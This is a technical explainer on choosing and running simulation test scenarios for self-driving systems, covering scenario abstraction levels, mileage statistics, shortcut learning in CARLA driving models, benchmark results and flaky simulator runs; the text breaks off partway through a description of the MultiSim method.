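# Choosing scenarios for simulation-based testing of self-driving systems and other agents

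## What is a test scenario, and why must testers choose among them?

In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a traffic situation, put a self-driving system into it, usually in a computer simulation, and judge how it drives. Waiting for the same situations to occur on real roads takes too long, and staging some of them there would endanger people. But a simulator can stage far more situations than anyone has time to run, so the verdict on a driving system depends on which ones the testers pick. Testers of software agents that play games or operate computers face a similar problem, but this section starts with driving because most of the vocabulary comes from there.

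### The parts of a test

A scenario describes the road, the weather, other road users and a sequence of events that the tested agent must handle. The usual technical definition is a series of scenes over time, where a scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them at one moment. In *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020) found no agreement on how long a scenario should last, but from their own experience put the typical length at around ten seconds.

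The system under test is what the testers are evaluating, which may be a complete driving system or a single function such as automatic emergency braking. The simulator is the program that simulates the rest of the world. Some simulators only calculate positions and speeds, while others also render what the car's cameras and other sensors would detect. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) covers only simulators that render sensor data, because a system that takes raw sensor data as input can't be tested without it.

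Every driving system also has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of road types, speeds, weather and places in which its makers designed it to operate. It can be very small; Riedmaier and colleagues mention one limited to a few hundred metres of road in good visibility. Testers use the ODD to decide where to look for scenarios. If a motorway system cannot handle a village street, that does not count as a failure, because its makers did not design it for village streets.

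A scenario alone contains no right answer. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario plus pass/fail criteria, and software engineers call the rule that decides between pass and fail the test oracle. "No collision" looks like the obvious oracle for driving, but nobody could avoid a car that swerves in one metre ahead. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping systems, therefore attaches conditions. In the text on Lexploria, a legal research site, the clause on cars cutting in applies if

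- the other car holds a steady speed below that of the tested car,
- its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before a set reference point, and
- the gap meets a minimum time to collision, which depends on the difference in speed.

Time to collision is the number of seconds until contact if both cars keep their current speed and direction. A run that does not meet these conditions can end in a crash without violating the clause.

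In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it sees next. If it brakes, for example, the car behind gets closer. An open-loop test lacks this feedback. Some manufacturers, for instance, run a new driving function passively in customers' cars, where it receives live sensor data but cannot steer or brake. Riedmaier and colleagues consider this a weakness, because other drivers might have reacted differently if the function had actually braked, and the recording does not capture how. Zhong and colleagues raise the same objection to simulations that replay recorded traffic, which quickly become unrealistic once the tested car leaves its original path.

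### One cut-in, from a sentence to fixed numbers

Engineers can describe a motorway event, such as a car in the next lane moving into the space ahead of the tested car, at four levels of detail. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three of them (functional, logical and concrete) because experts discussing hazards want plain language, but a test bench needs exact numbers in machine-readable form. Other researchers added the abstract level, between functional and logical, in 2021.

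The functional scenario is a sentence: "On a two-lane motorway, a car in the left lane cuts in ahead of the tested car." The French government's transport directorate has published a list of functional scenarios (DGITM, 2025).

In the abstract scenario, the sentence becomes a set of conditions that software can check. At the start, the other car is in the lane to the left. At the end, it is in the tested car's lane, less than 50 metres ahead. The scenario doesn't specify how it gets there. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) describe an overtaking manoeuvre this way in a standard language, OpenSCENARIO DSL. One car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another and must finish 5 to 10 metres ahead of it in the same lane. Their tool uses a logic solver to find a plan that meets the conditions and a motion planner to turn the plan into drivable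 paths. A monitor then checks the finished run against the original description, and the whole process takes minutes.

The logical scenario names the quantities that may vary and gives each a range. The concrete scenario picks one value from every range. With invented but plausible figures, the cut-in looks like this:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tested car | 90–135 km/h, in steps of 5 | 120 km/h |
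| Speed of the other car | 60–105 km/h, in steps of 5 | 90 km/h |
| Gap when the lane change begins | 5–50 m, in steps of 5 | 30 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2–6.5 s, in steps of 0.5 | 3 s |
| Braking by the other car afterwards | 0–4.5 m/s², in steps of 0.5 | 2 m/s² |

In the concrete version, the tested car is closing at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, so the time to collision at the start is 3.6 seconds. Menzel and colleagues also let the writer of a logical scenario attach a probability distribution to each range, showing how often each value occurs in reality. This matters when testers want to turn test results into a failure rate.

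*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) defines these levels mathematically. A concrete scenario is a function C: T → S that assigns a scene to each moment in a stretch of time T. A logical scenario, once the models of how the cars behave are fixed, is a function from a parameter space X to concrete scenarios. For the cut-in, X has five dimensions. An abstract scenario is a logical formula that represents every concrete scenario satisfying it. The writer of a logical scenario must specify a parameter for each thing that can vary, whereas an abstract scenario lets anything vary that its conditions do not mention. Logical scenarios are easier to sample from, though.

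The fixed numbers in the right-hand column specify how the run begins and what the other car will do, but the rest of the event depends on how the tested system drives. Neurohr and colleagues point out that the 2018 definition was unclear on this, and they distinguish the specification written before a run from the full record of movements that exists after it. Two driving systems can meet the same specification and produce quite different records.

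### Counting the versions

Each parameter in the table has ten values, so this one cut-in has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 concrete versions. At ten seconds each, that is about eleven and a half days of simulated driving, which is feasible. But this covers only two cars on a straight, dry road. Adding ten grades of rain would bring the total to a million. Adding a third car instead, with five parameters of its own, would bring it to ten billion, or more than 3,000 years of driving.

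The choice of ten values per parameter is also arbitrary. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) explains that the count depends on the number of variables, the width of their ranges and the size of the steps. Using twenty values instead of ten would raise the number of versions from 100,000 to 3.2 million, and continuous ranges would allow infinitely many. Commercial tools use coarse steps. Foretellix, which makes test software, documents a *Vehicle Cut In evaluation scenario* that sorts the starting gap into ten bands of 10 metres, the other car's speed into fifteen bands of 10 mph and its sideways offset into eight bands of half a metre. With a choice of left or right, these items alone make 2,400 combinations.

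Neurohr and colleagues report that producing thousands of versions from a logical scenario usually takes only seconds. Running them takes much longer. Some are hardly worth running, and Riedmaier and colleagues would discard cut-ins where the gap is large and the car in front is faster. Such pruning helps, but it only slightly reduces the total of ten billion.

### Why road mileage cannot settle the matter

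Testers could avoid choosing altogether by driving on public roads and letting traffic supply the scenarios. How far would they have to drive?

Suppose a system fails in any single run with probability p, and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest value they cannot rule out solves

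(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, three hundred runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of one in a hundred.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to road testing, treating each mile as a run. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a self-driving fleet must drive n = 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

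That estimate is optimistic because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate a fatality rate of 1.09 to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Testers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers. Less serious harms are much easier to measure because they are more common. With a clean record, 3.9 million miles are enough for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

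Since then at least one fleet has grown large enough for some of these comparisons. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. The Drive's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers* reports on a study of about 50 million Waymo miles that found fewer crashes per mile than among human drivers, with serious reservations about the available data. The mileage argument is therefore weaker for crashes, but it still holds for deaths. Even if no one had died in those 170.7 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.76 per 100 million miles, above the human rate Kalra and Paddock used. Miles driven after deployment also can't help anyone decide whether to deploy in the first place. And the system keeps changing, and according to Kalra and Paddock, verifying each change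 statistically takes many millions more miles.

The rule of three also requires the runs to be independent draws from the situations the claim is about. Miles driven without a failure on the surface streets of Phoenix put no bound on the failure rate on a snowy motorway. Testers who ran all 100,000 cut-ins without a failure could not claim that the system fails in at most 3 of every 100,000 real cut-ins, because their grid gives a 5-metre gap the same weight as a 50-metre gap, and real drivers don't leave the two equally often. Repeating a run adds nothing if the simulator produces the same result every time.

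Suppose instead that the testers draw 3,000 cut-ins at random from the distribution found in recorded traffic. If the system passes all of them, the result does support an upper bound of about one failure per thousand cut-ins, provided the simulator is close enough to reality and the roads and traffic are like those in the recordings.

### Generating scenarios and selecting them

There are too many versions to run and too many miles to drive, so testers must use a sample. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a congressional subcommittee that a driving test like the one people take could demonstrate basic skills but could not assess safety performance. A better sample requires two separate tasks, which Riedmaier and colleagues place on either side of a scenario database.

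Generation adds scenarios to the database. Engineers write scenarios from expert knowledge, traffic rules and road-building guidelines, or extract them from recordings. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), for example, contains concrete scenarios taken from highway recordings to match UN Regulation 157. Selection means choosing which concrete scenarios in the database to run. Testers can miss an important situation because nobody generated it, or because they chose other scenarios from a large database. Automated search partly combines generation and selection, since it uses the results of earlier runs to propose new scenarios.

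Testers choose scenarios on three main grounds. They can aim for coverage, spreading their runs so that every part of the described space gets some. They can go by likelihood of failure, concentrating on situations that seem likely to end in a crash, such as short gaps and hard braking. Or they can go by exposure, running each kind of situation about as often as drivers meet it in real traffic.

These aims conflict. Riedmaier and colleagues consider searching for difficult cases a very efficient way to find failures but a poor basis for an overall safety figure. To estimate accident probabilities, testers need to know how often each scenario occurs. If they know only the ranges of the scenario parameters, they can report how much of the parameter space they covered, which is a weaker claim.

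## Why can a driving agent pass in one simulated environment and fail in another?

If a driving system handles every version of one cut-in on a straight, dry motorway, its testers know how it behaves on that motorway. They usually want to conclude how it will behave elsewhere too, and that conclusion can be wrong for several reasons. The agent may have trained on the same situations used in the test. It may have learned to react to something that merely coincided with the right action, such as traffic cones next to a blocked lane. Or it may always fail in one kind of situation that is too rare in the test to change the average score much.

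Much of the evidence comes from CARLA, an open-source simulator that runs on a game engine and is the academic standard for closed-loop driving tests. The agents are mostly neural networks trained to imitate an expert, a hand-written program that drives many routes using exact positions from the simulator.

### When the test repeats the training

CARLA comes with a fixed set of scenarios and a small number of objects, and researchers commonly test a model on the same scenarios they trained it on. Suppose a model has encountered the same roadworks, with the same sign and cones, thousands of times. If it steers round them in the test, it may have learned that cars need free space to drive into, or it may have memorised a path for that arrangement of objects. It passes in both cases, so telling them apart requires testing it in a situation it has not practised.

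A driving agent can score much lower on a map that was missing from its training data. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) tested this in *PlanT 2.0* with a small network of the same name, which plans a path from a list of nearby objects and their positions, without a camera. They ran it on CARLA's official validation routes, which lie in a large map called Town 13. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations, and the researchers used a version adapted for long routes. The model scored 28.6 when Town 13 supplied almost 40% of its training data, and 13.4 when Town 13 was left out. It still completed 83% of the distance, down from 91%, so most of the loss came from infractions. Some of the drop may be due to less varied training data rather than the unfamiliar map, because the researchers repeated samples from the other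 maps to keep the amount of data constant.

A model can even score well without seeing the traffic. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested a model without camera images on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark in which a model receives one moment from a real recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. Instead, the model received up to ten stored memories from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot, along with the car's speed, acceleration and turn command. These inputs could indicate a crosswalk ahead but not whether anyone was on it. The model scored 91.1 out of 100, compared with 93.7 for the original model with cameras and 72.9 for a version with neither cameras nor memories.

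This is partly because four seconds is short. If the car is already braking when the clip starts, continuing to brake is usually right. The model without cameras also drove more cautiously in places where traffic tends to be dense. Löwens and colleagues checked whether ordinary camera models do well because they have memorised the test locations, but results on geographically separate data did not support that. Their finding is therefore mainly about the benchmark, which does not strongly require a model to react to the traffic in front of it. The same camera-free method lost far more performance in two closed-loop benchmarks.

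### Learning the cue instead of the road

In shortcut learning, a model learns to rely on a cue that accompanies the right action in the training data, so it can fail where the cue no longer accompanies that action. Because PlanT 2.0 takes object positions as input, Gerstenecker and colleagues could delete or move a single object and see how the planned path changed.

The first test used roadworks, which in CARLA consist of a large warning sign with cones behind it. When the cones were removed but the sign was left in the lane, the model planned a path straight into the sign. When the whole site was moved to the opposite lane, the model swerved as if its own lane were blocked.

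Another shortcut comes from the training data. The expert pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, and the data contain only successful drives, so a car that has already turned out of its lane nearly always has a clear road ahead. The car's own angle therefore predicts the expert's next action about as well as the oncoming traffic does, and training gives the agent no reason to rely on the traffic instead. The researchers manually rotated the car in four scenes where oncoming cars made overtaking unsafe. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the agent's predicted speed jumped to that of normal driving.

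A third case depends on how CARLA times its events. In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the agent. The arrangement of parked cars is unique to that scenario, so PlanT 2.0 learned to brake when it saw that arrangement, before the parked car had moved. But CARLA times the car's departure by the agent's speed, so braking early delays it. The agent then gets closer to the still-parked car than it ever did in training. Below about six metres, it predicts driving on at 36 km/h, into the car that is about to pull out.

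Other faults come from how the expert drives in the demonstrations. It passes obstacles with very little room, so a small error in copying it causes a scrape. It also changes lanes along nearly the same curve every time, so the model cannot steer more sharply when it starts closer to the obstacle. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more effort into varied training data, but concede that some of these faults may be specific to CARLA or to this expert.

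### How an average hides a failure

An agent that fails at every blocked road can still pass 95% of a test if only one scenario in twenty has a blocked road. An early example comes from nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator that replays scenes from real recorded traffic. PDM-Closed, which won the nuPlan competition, uses hand-written rules to follow the centre of a lane and by design can't change lanes. Yet it scored 92 out of 100 on a standard selection of nuPlan scenarios.

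Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, added obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. Their benchmark, interPlan, has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight situations. PDM-Closed had the best score of the eight existing planners they tested, at 42. GameFormer, a learned planner, scored 75 on nuPlan but 11 on interPlan.

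PDM-Closed's score of 42 is an average. It scored 74 at edging around parked vehicles, 18 at construction zones, 9 at overtaking through the oncoming lane and 0 at accident sites. It scored 62 in the lane-change scenarios because it drove safely and comfortably, even though it never reached the target lane.

The researchers looked for hard cases already present in nuPlan. In the standard selection, they found 51 scenarios where PDM-Closed scored below 60%. Twenty were simulation faults, such as a car that began the run off the road. Eight involved simulated drivers doing unrealistic things like running a red light, and thirteen were basic errors such as getting stuck at a stop line. None of the 51 contained an interactive lane change. PDM-Closed's average score was high partly because the recordings contained so few situations it could not handle.

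Planners have improved since then. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a planner that combines rules with a language model and scores 74 on interPlan.

Agents with similar average scores can also behave in opposite ways. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, placed two parked cars in CARLA and narrowed the gap between them from 3.64 metres to zero. TFv6 and BridgeDrive, two recent learned agents, had overall driving scores of 75.5 and 71.8 across this and two other series of tests. At the widths the researchers had classed as blocked, TFv6 stopped in all twelve runs, while BridgeDrive drove into the cars in all twelve. Another agent, SimLingo, also hit the cars every time, yet it got the highest driving score of any agent at those widths, 52.2. The agents that stopped every time scored between 37.8 and 40.6. A car that forces its way through completes more of the route,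 which can outweigh the collision penalty, although it did not for BridgeDrive, which scored 36.1.

### Fail2Drive and its matched routes

An agent may fail an unfamiliar scenario for reasons other than the unfamiliar part, such as a sharper bend in the road or heavier traffic. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) addresses this by building its test from pairs of routes.

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short routes in Town 13, with an average route length of 219 metres. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA scenario or, in some cases, an ordinary stretch of road with no event. The other has the same location, road geometry, starting positions, traffic and destination, but with one targeted change, such as a deer crossing instead of a pedestrian. Any difficult bend is present in both runs, so the difference between the two scores can be attributed to the deer.

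That difference is the generalization gap. Gerstenecker and colleagues express it as a percentage of the familiar score, which *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, writes as

100 × (M_shifted − M_familiar) ÷ M_familiar,

where M is whichever score is of interest. SimLingo, for instance, succeeded on 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the shifted ones. That is a loss of 24.3 percentage points but a relative drop of 30.6%.

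The researchers ran seven learned models and one rule-based expert, with three random seeds each:

| Model | Main input | Success, familiar routes | Success, shifted routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | six cameras, language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
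| SimLingo | one camera, language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | full simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The seven learned models' success rates were on average 22.8% lower on the shifted routes than on the familiar ones, a drop of about 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 was the best of them on familiar routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on the shifted ones. Poor vision can't explain PlanT 2.0's drop, because it receives the exact position of each object.

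The 17 new scenario classes fall into four categories. Gerstenecker and colleagues compared the categories by the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, which is low if either is low. They used results from the four models that drove reliably on familiar routes.

The models did fairly well when only the appearance changed and a familiar reaction was still right. These "longitudinal visual" scenarios require slowing or stopping for an animal, a defaced stop sign or a car whose brake lights don't work. The combined score fell by 7.2% on average in them. The models were more likely to react correctly to animals with long, upright legs, such as deer, than to pigs or crocodiles. They also coped well with irrelevant objects beside the road, though PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre around roadworks that were not in its lane.

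Steering around unfamiliar obstacles was much harder, and the combined score fell by about 34%. Removing the main warning sign from a construction site lowered TransFuser++'s already low score from 33 to 0. Removing the cones but leaving the sign lowered PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to 0. This confirms in closed loop what the researchers had found by editing the model's input. When large, unfamiliar objects blocked the lane, no model scored above 23, even though the objects were plainly visible in the camera images and the laser data.

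Behavioural scenarios, which require actions the models had rarely or never seen, produced the largest drop, 53.6%. In one of them, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove them. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its score there. TransFuser++ lost only 26.7%, but in one recorded case it correctly detected the vehicle across the road and still planned to continue at full speed. In an extreme version, the road is blocked by a wall, usually printed with a photograph of a road, and all four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo also hit groups of pedestrians walking along its lane in 87% of cases, and often described them as a car or a cyclist that it was following.

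The contrast between 53.6% and 7.2%, however, partly reflects differences in the familiar routes. In the deer pair, both routes require braking, and only the animal's appearance and shape are new. For the blocked road, the wall and the walking pedestrians, the familiar route has no event, so the drop includes the difficulty of handling any event as well as the effect of its being unfamiliar. A better comparison would need a familiar obstacle at which the car must stop and wait, but the models' training included only obstacles they could drive around.

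The results are also noisy. The 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, an average of about six per class, so the figures for single scenarios are much less certain than the overall drop. CARLA can also produce different results from the same setup. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same random seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched until a collision, after which the physics diverged. Matching the traffic in a pair therefore does not remove all chance differences, so results also need to be averaged over seeds and routes.

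### What the expert can and cannot prove

An impossible test would also produce a large drop, for example if an obstacle permanently blocked the road. The last row of the table is included to check for this. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended an existing rule-based expert to cover their new scenarios, and it succeeded on 95.3% of the shifted routes, so almost all of them are solvable by a car that obeys CARLA's physics.

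The expert's score does not show that hand-written rules generalize better than learned driving, because the programmers knew the new scenarios when they wrote the rules, while the learned models had not been trained on them.

A failure by the expert also doesn't prove that a route is impossible. In another series of tests by Bulat and colleagues, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left at least 2.32 metres free. An expert of the same family hit the machine in all 36 runs, while HiP-AD, a learned model, got past cleanly in 20 of 36. A tester who relied on the expert would have discarded the whole series as unsolvable. Bulat and colleagues instead measure the free width. This is more reliable for static obstacles, but it requires a declared safety margin to decide which widths count as passable.

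### Simple turns in closed loop

Fail2Drive deliberately uses only rare scenarios, whereas *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary left and right turns of about 90 degrees at junctions. Its 269 turns come from three closed-loop simulators (HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey), which reconstruct photorealistic scenes from recordings of real drives.

Four of the tested models had results on the second version of NAVSIM. In open-loop testing, their plans succeeded on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns under a strict rule. In closed-loop testing, the same models had pass rates between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even under a more relaxed rule.

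| | NAVSIM v2 score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The open-loop ranking of the four models is exactly reversed on AlpaSim but roughly holds on HUGSIM. The margins of error are wide, especially on HUGSIM, so the exact order in any one column is uncertain, but garage's lead on AlpaSim is much larger than the margins of error.

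The open-loop test misses this partly because the car is already turning in about half of NAVSIM's turn samples, so the model only has to continue the turn. When the turn has not yet begun, a plan to drive straight on rarely leaves the road within four seconds and scores almost as well as a turn. More importantly, every plan in the test starts at or near a position that a human driver reached, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes.

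To find out what goes wrong in closed loop, Gao and colleagues started the car from eight slightly different positions before each HUGSIM turn. On 23% to 41% of the turns, most models passed from some starts and failed from others. Successful and failed runs looked nearly alike ten metres before the junction and diverged inside it. Rotating the car by 4 degrees towards the outside of the turn at the junction entrance made WA-JEPA fail 14 of 44 turns that it otherwise passed. Moving cars sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error turned 7 of 10 failed turns into passes for garage, and 20 of 42 for a group of three models. Corrections of the same size in a random direction did so for none of garage's failed turns and one of the group's.

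A heading error of a few degrees is enough to make the model fail many turns, because it corrects the error too weakly. The experiments do not show why. The direction of the harmful error also differed between models. On Odyssey, replacing the program that converts plans into steering halved the number of turns one model passed, so a pass rate partly reflects the simulator's steering program.

The simulator used to develop a model also matters. Developers had trained each of five models, or reported its results, on only one of the three simulators. These models passed an average of 64% of the turns in that simulator and 36% in the other two. Some of them had never driven in that simulator's scenes, but their developers may still have chosen the version that scored best there.

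The overall scores showed little of this. On HUGSIM, garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46, yet one passes 51% of the turns and the other 68%. Failed turns account for only 8–12% of the lost score, because HUGSIM's scenarios mostly test how a car reacts to other vehicles, some of which steer straight at it. Gao and colleagues recommend reporting success for each manoeuvre alongside the total score.

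A driving agent that scores well on one benchmark can also fail often in simulated emergencies. Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned models succeeded in 62% of cases on NavSafe-∞, a photorealistic benchmark of 28 kinds of safety-relevant events, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner. Gains in open-loop score did not reliably lead to better results on the benchmark. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) gives a NavSafe-∞ success rate of 29.4% for an imitation-trained version of ReCogDrive, a model with a published NAVSIM score of 90.8.

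### Are these faults of research models in a game engine?

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their conclusions to controlled tests in simulation and do not claim that their results carry over to real driving. A developer of commercial driving systems could still object that university models trained on a few hundred hours of game graphics are bound to be brittle, and that nobody plans to put them on a road. The researchers accept part of this objection, but argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary, although not sufficient, for robustness on the road, and that most of these situations can't be staged with real cars.

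The word "necessary" seems too strong. A model trained on real images could fail in CARLA because the graphics differ from those images, and still recognise real hay bales. The paired routes support a narrower claim, that the models as trained drove well at these exact locations and stopped doing so after one change. But CARLA's small stock of scenarios may itself encourage the shortcuts, which is why Gao and colleagues left CARLA out of their own study.

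The problem still occurs with real images. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) applied the paired method to camera images from real drives. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car on the path the recorded car later took, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. An ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images. The researchers then compared each model's plan for the edited scene with its plan for the original.

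For four of the six models, showing them the hazard increased the share of safe plans by 5.6 percentage points at best and usually by less than one. Nvidia's Alpamayo models reacted more, but Alpamayo 1.5 in its best setting still produced an unsafe plan in 62% of cases with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead. The Alpamayo models often mentioned the pedestrian in their written reasoning but then did not brake enough. Theodoridis and colleagues scored a single four-second plan, so a car that replans several times a second might do better.

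These results make it hard to attribute the failures to the game engine alone. The objection about research models is harder to answer, because all the tested systems are research or openly released models. None of these experiments tests a commercial robotaxi system, whose makers have far more data and can add separate safety layers. Whether a particular failure would recur in a different simulator is a separate question.

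Training can also fix some of these failures quickly. A short round of extra training on edited scenes taught ReCogDrive to brake hard for hazards, including unfamiliar objects and hazards in fully real scenes, with almost no loss in its normal driving. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trained a model on situations that its own driving had led it into. On Fail2Drive's shifted routes, that model's success rate was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. It also stopped at the fully blocked road, a scenario missing from its training. A model that had practised on the blocked road could have passed from memory, and Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, scenario definitions or new objects.

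## Do failures found in one simulator hold in another, and on a real road?

Fail2Drive's paired routes kept the simulator the same and changed one thing in the scenario. Testers can also run one scenario in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a lane-keeping system driving the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG, so at least one of those results must be a poor guide to what a real car would do.

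A simulated test can produce a false failure, in which the system fails in simulation but would have coped on the road, so engineers waste time on a fault that does not exist. A missed failure, in which the system passes in simulation but would have failed on the road, is more dangerous because nobody investigates a test that the system passed.

### Where the differences come from

Each simulator has its own model of how a car moves. BeamNG uses soft-body physics, in which parts of the car can bend, while Udacity and Donkey treat the car as a rigid body. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the Udacity car could not steer as sharply as the other two cars, and they suspect that this caused many of the failures that occurred only in Udacity.

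A system that drives by camera also depends on how the simulator draws the road. In BeamNG, the tested cars often moved into the left lane shortly before the road ended, which they did not do in Udacity or Donkey. Rendering may be the cause, but the researchers did not test this.

Timing also affects the result. A simulator advances in small steps, and at each step the driving system receives sensor data and returns a command. Some set-ups pause the simulated world until the command arrives. Others keep it running, so the result depends partly on how fast the computer is. At 20 steps per second and 50 km/h, the car travels another 0.7 metres if a braking command arrives one step late.

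Testers may not know that two runs began differently. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA does not record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it actually placed in the scene.

Test results can also differ between commercial simulators. Sorokin and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Borg and colleagues, who tested a pedestrian detection system in two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and found that the safety violations were inconsistent between them.

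### The same test, run twice

Before comparing two simulators, testers need to know how much results vary within one. A test is flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the test or the driving system.

Some randomness is deliberate, as when a programmer lets a simulated pedestrian choose at random between behaviours seen in real life. Testers can control this by fixing the random seed. Accidental randomness is harder to control. It can come from bugs, rounding errors or the order in which parallel parts of the program finish, and *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names physics calculations and image rendering as further sources.

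Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) measured the accidental kind in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* by running 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each. They tested TransFuser++, a driving system whose own randomness they could control. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the ten runs did not all produce the same violations. This is a stricter test than pass or fail, since a scenario also counts as flaky if the car runs one red light the first time and two the second. They found no flaky scenarios in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator.

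At one four-way junction, the tested car met a red car and the runs ended in four different ways:

- it crossed safely
- it collided with the red car
- neither car could move
- it got stuck, then pushed on and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

Bulat and colleagues had seen runs of one scenario diverge only after a collision. At this junction, the runs diverged earlier, so some ended in a collision and others did not.

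In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) distinguish soft from hard flakiness. Soft flakiness is the difference between the highest and lowest scores from repeated runs of the same test, where the score might be the smallest distance to another car. A test is hard flaky if some runs pass and others fail. Across five combinations of driving system and simulator, using CARLA and BeamNG, the share of hard flaky tests ranged from 1% to 74% and was lowest for the combination that tested only lane keeping.

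Some of the odd runs are easy to spot. In one, a car left the road for no apparent reason, entered a parking lot and crashed into a building. But in another example, the car narrowly missed a bicycle in one run and hit it in the next, and both runs looked realistic.

Amini and colleagues also compared running each random test once with running it several times and keeping the worst result. Repetition exposed between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the set-up. Keeping the worst of several runs tends to find more failures, but the top of this range shows that single runs can miss hundreds. If a system fails a scenario in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the failure, while ten runs have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of all missing it.

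Some researchers remove flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) excluded them from its dataset; they made up 1% to 5% of cases, depending on the definition of failure. Removing them makes sense when training a classifier on clean labels, but it is a bad habit in safety testing, because a system that hits a cyclist in three runs out of ten may well have a fault. Testers would do better to repeat the scenario and report how often the system fails.

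### MultiSim: failures that recur elsewhere

Sorokin and colleagues wanted to find simulator-agnostic failures, meaning failures that recur when the same scenario runs in a different simulator. Their method, MultiSim, is an automated search that generates roads, runs them and builds new roads from the most promising ones. It runs every road in two simulators and records four numbers:

1. how far the car strayed from the lane centre in the first simulator
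2. how far it strayed in the second
3. the difference between these two distances
4. how much the road differs from earlier ones.

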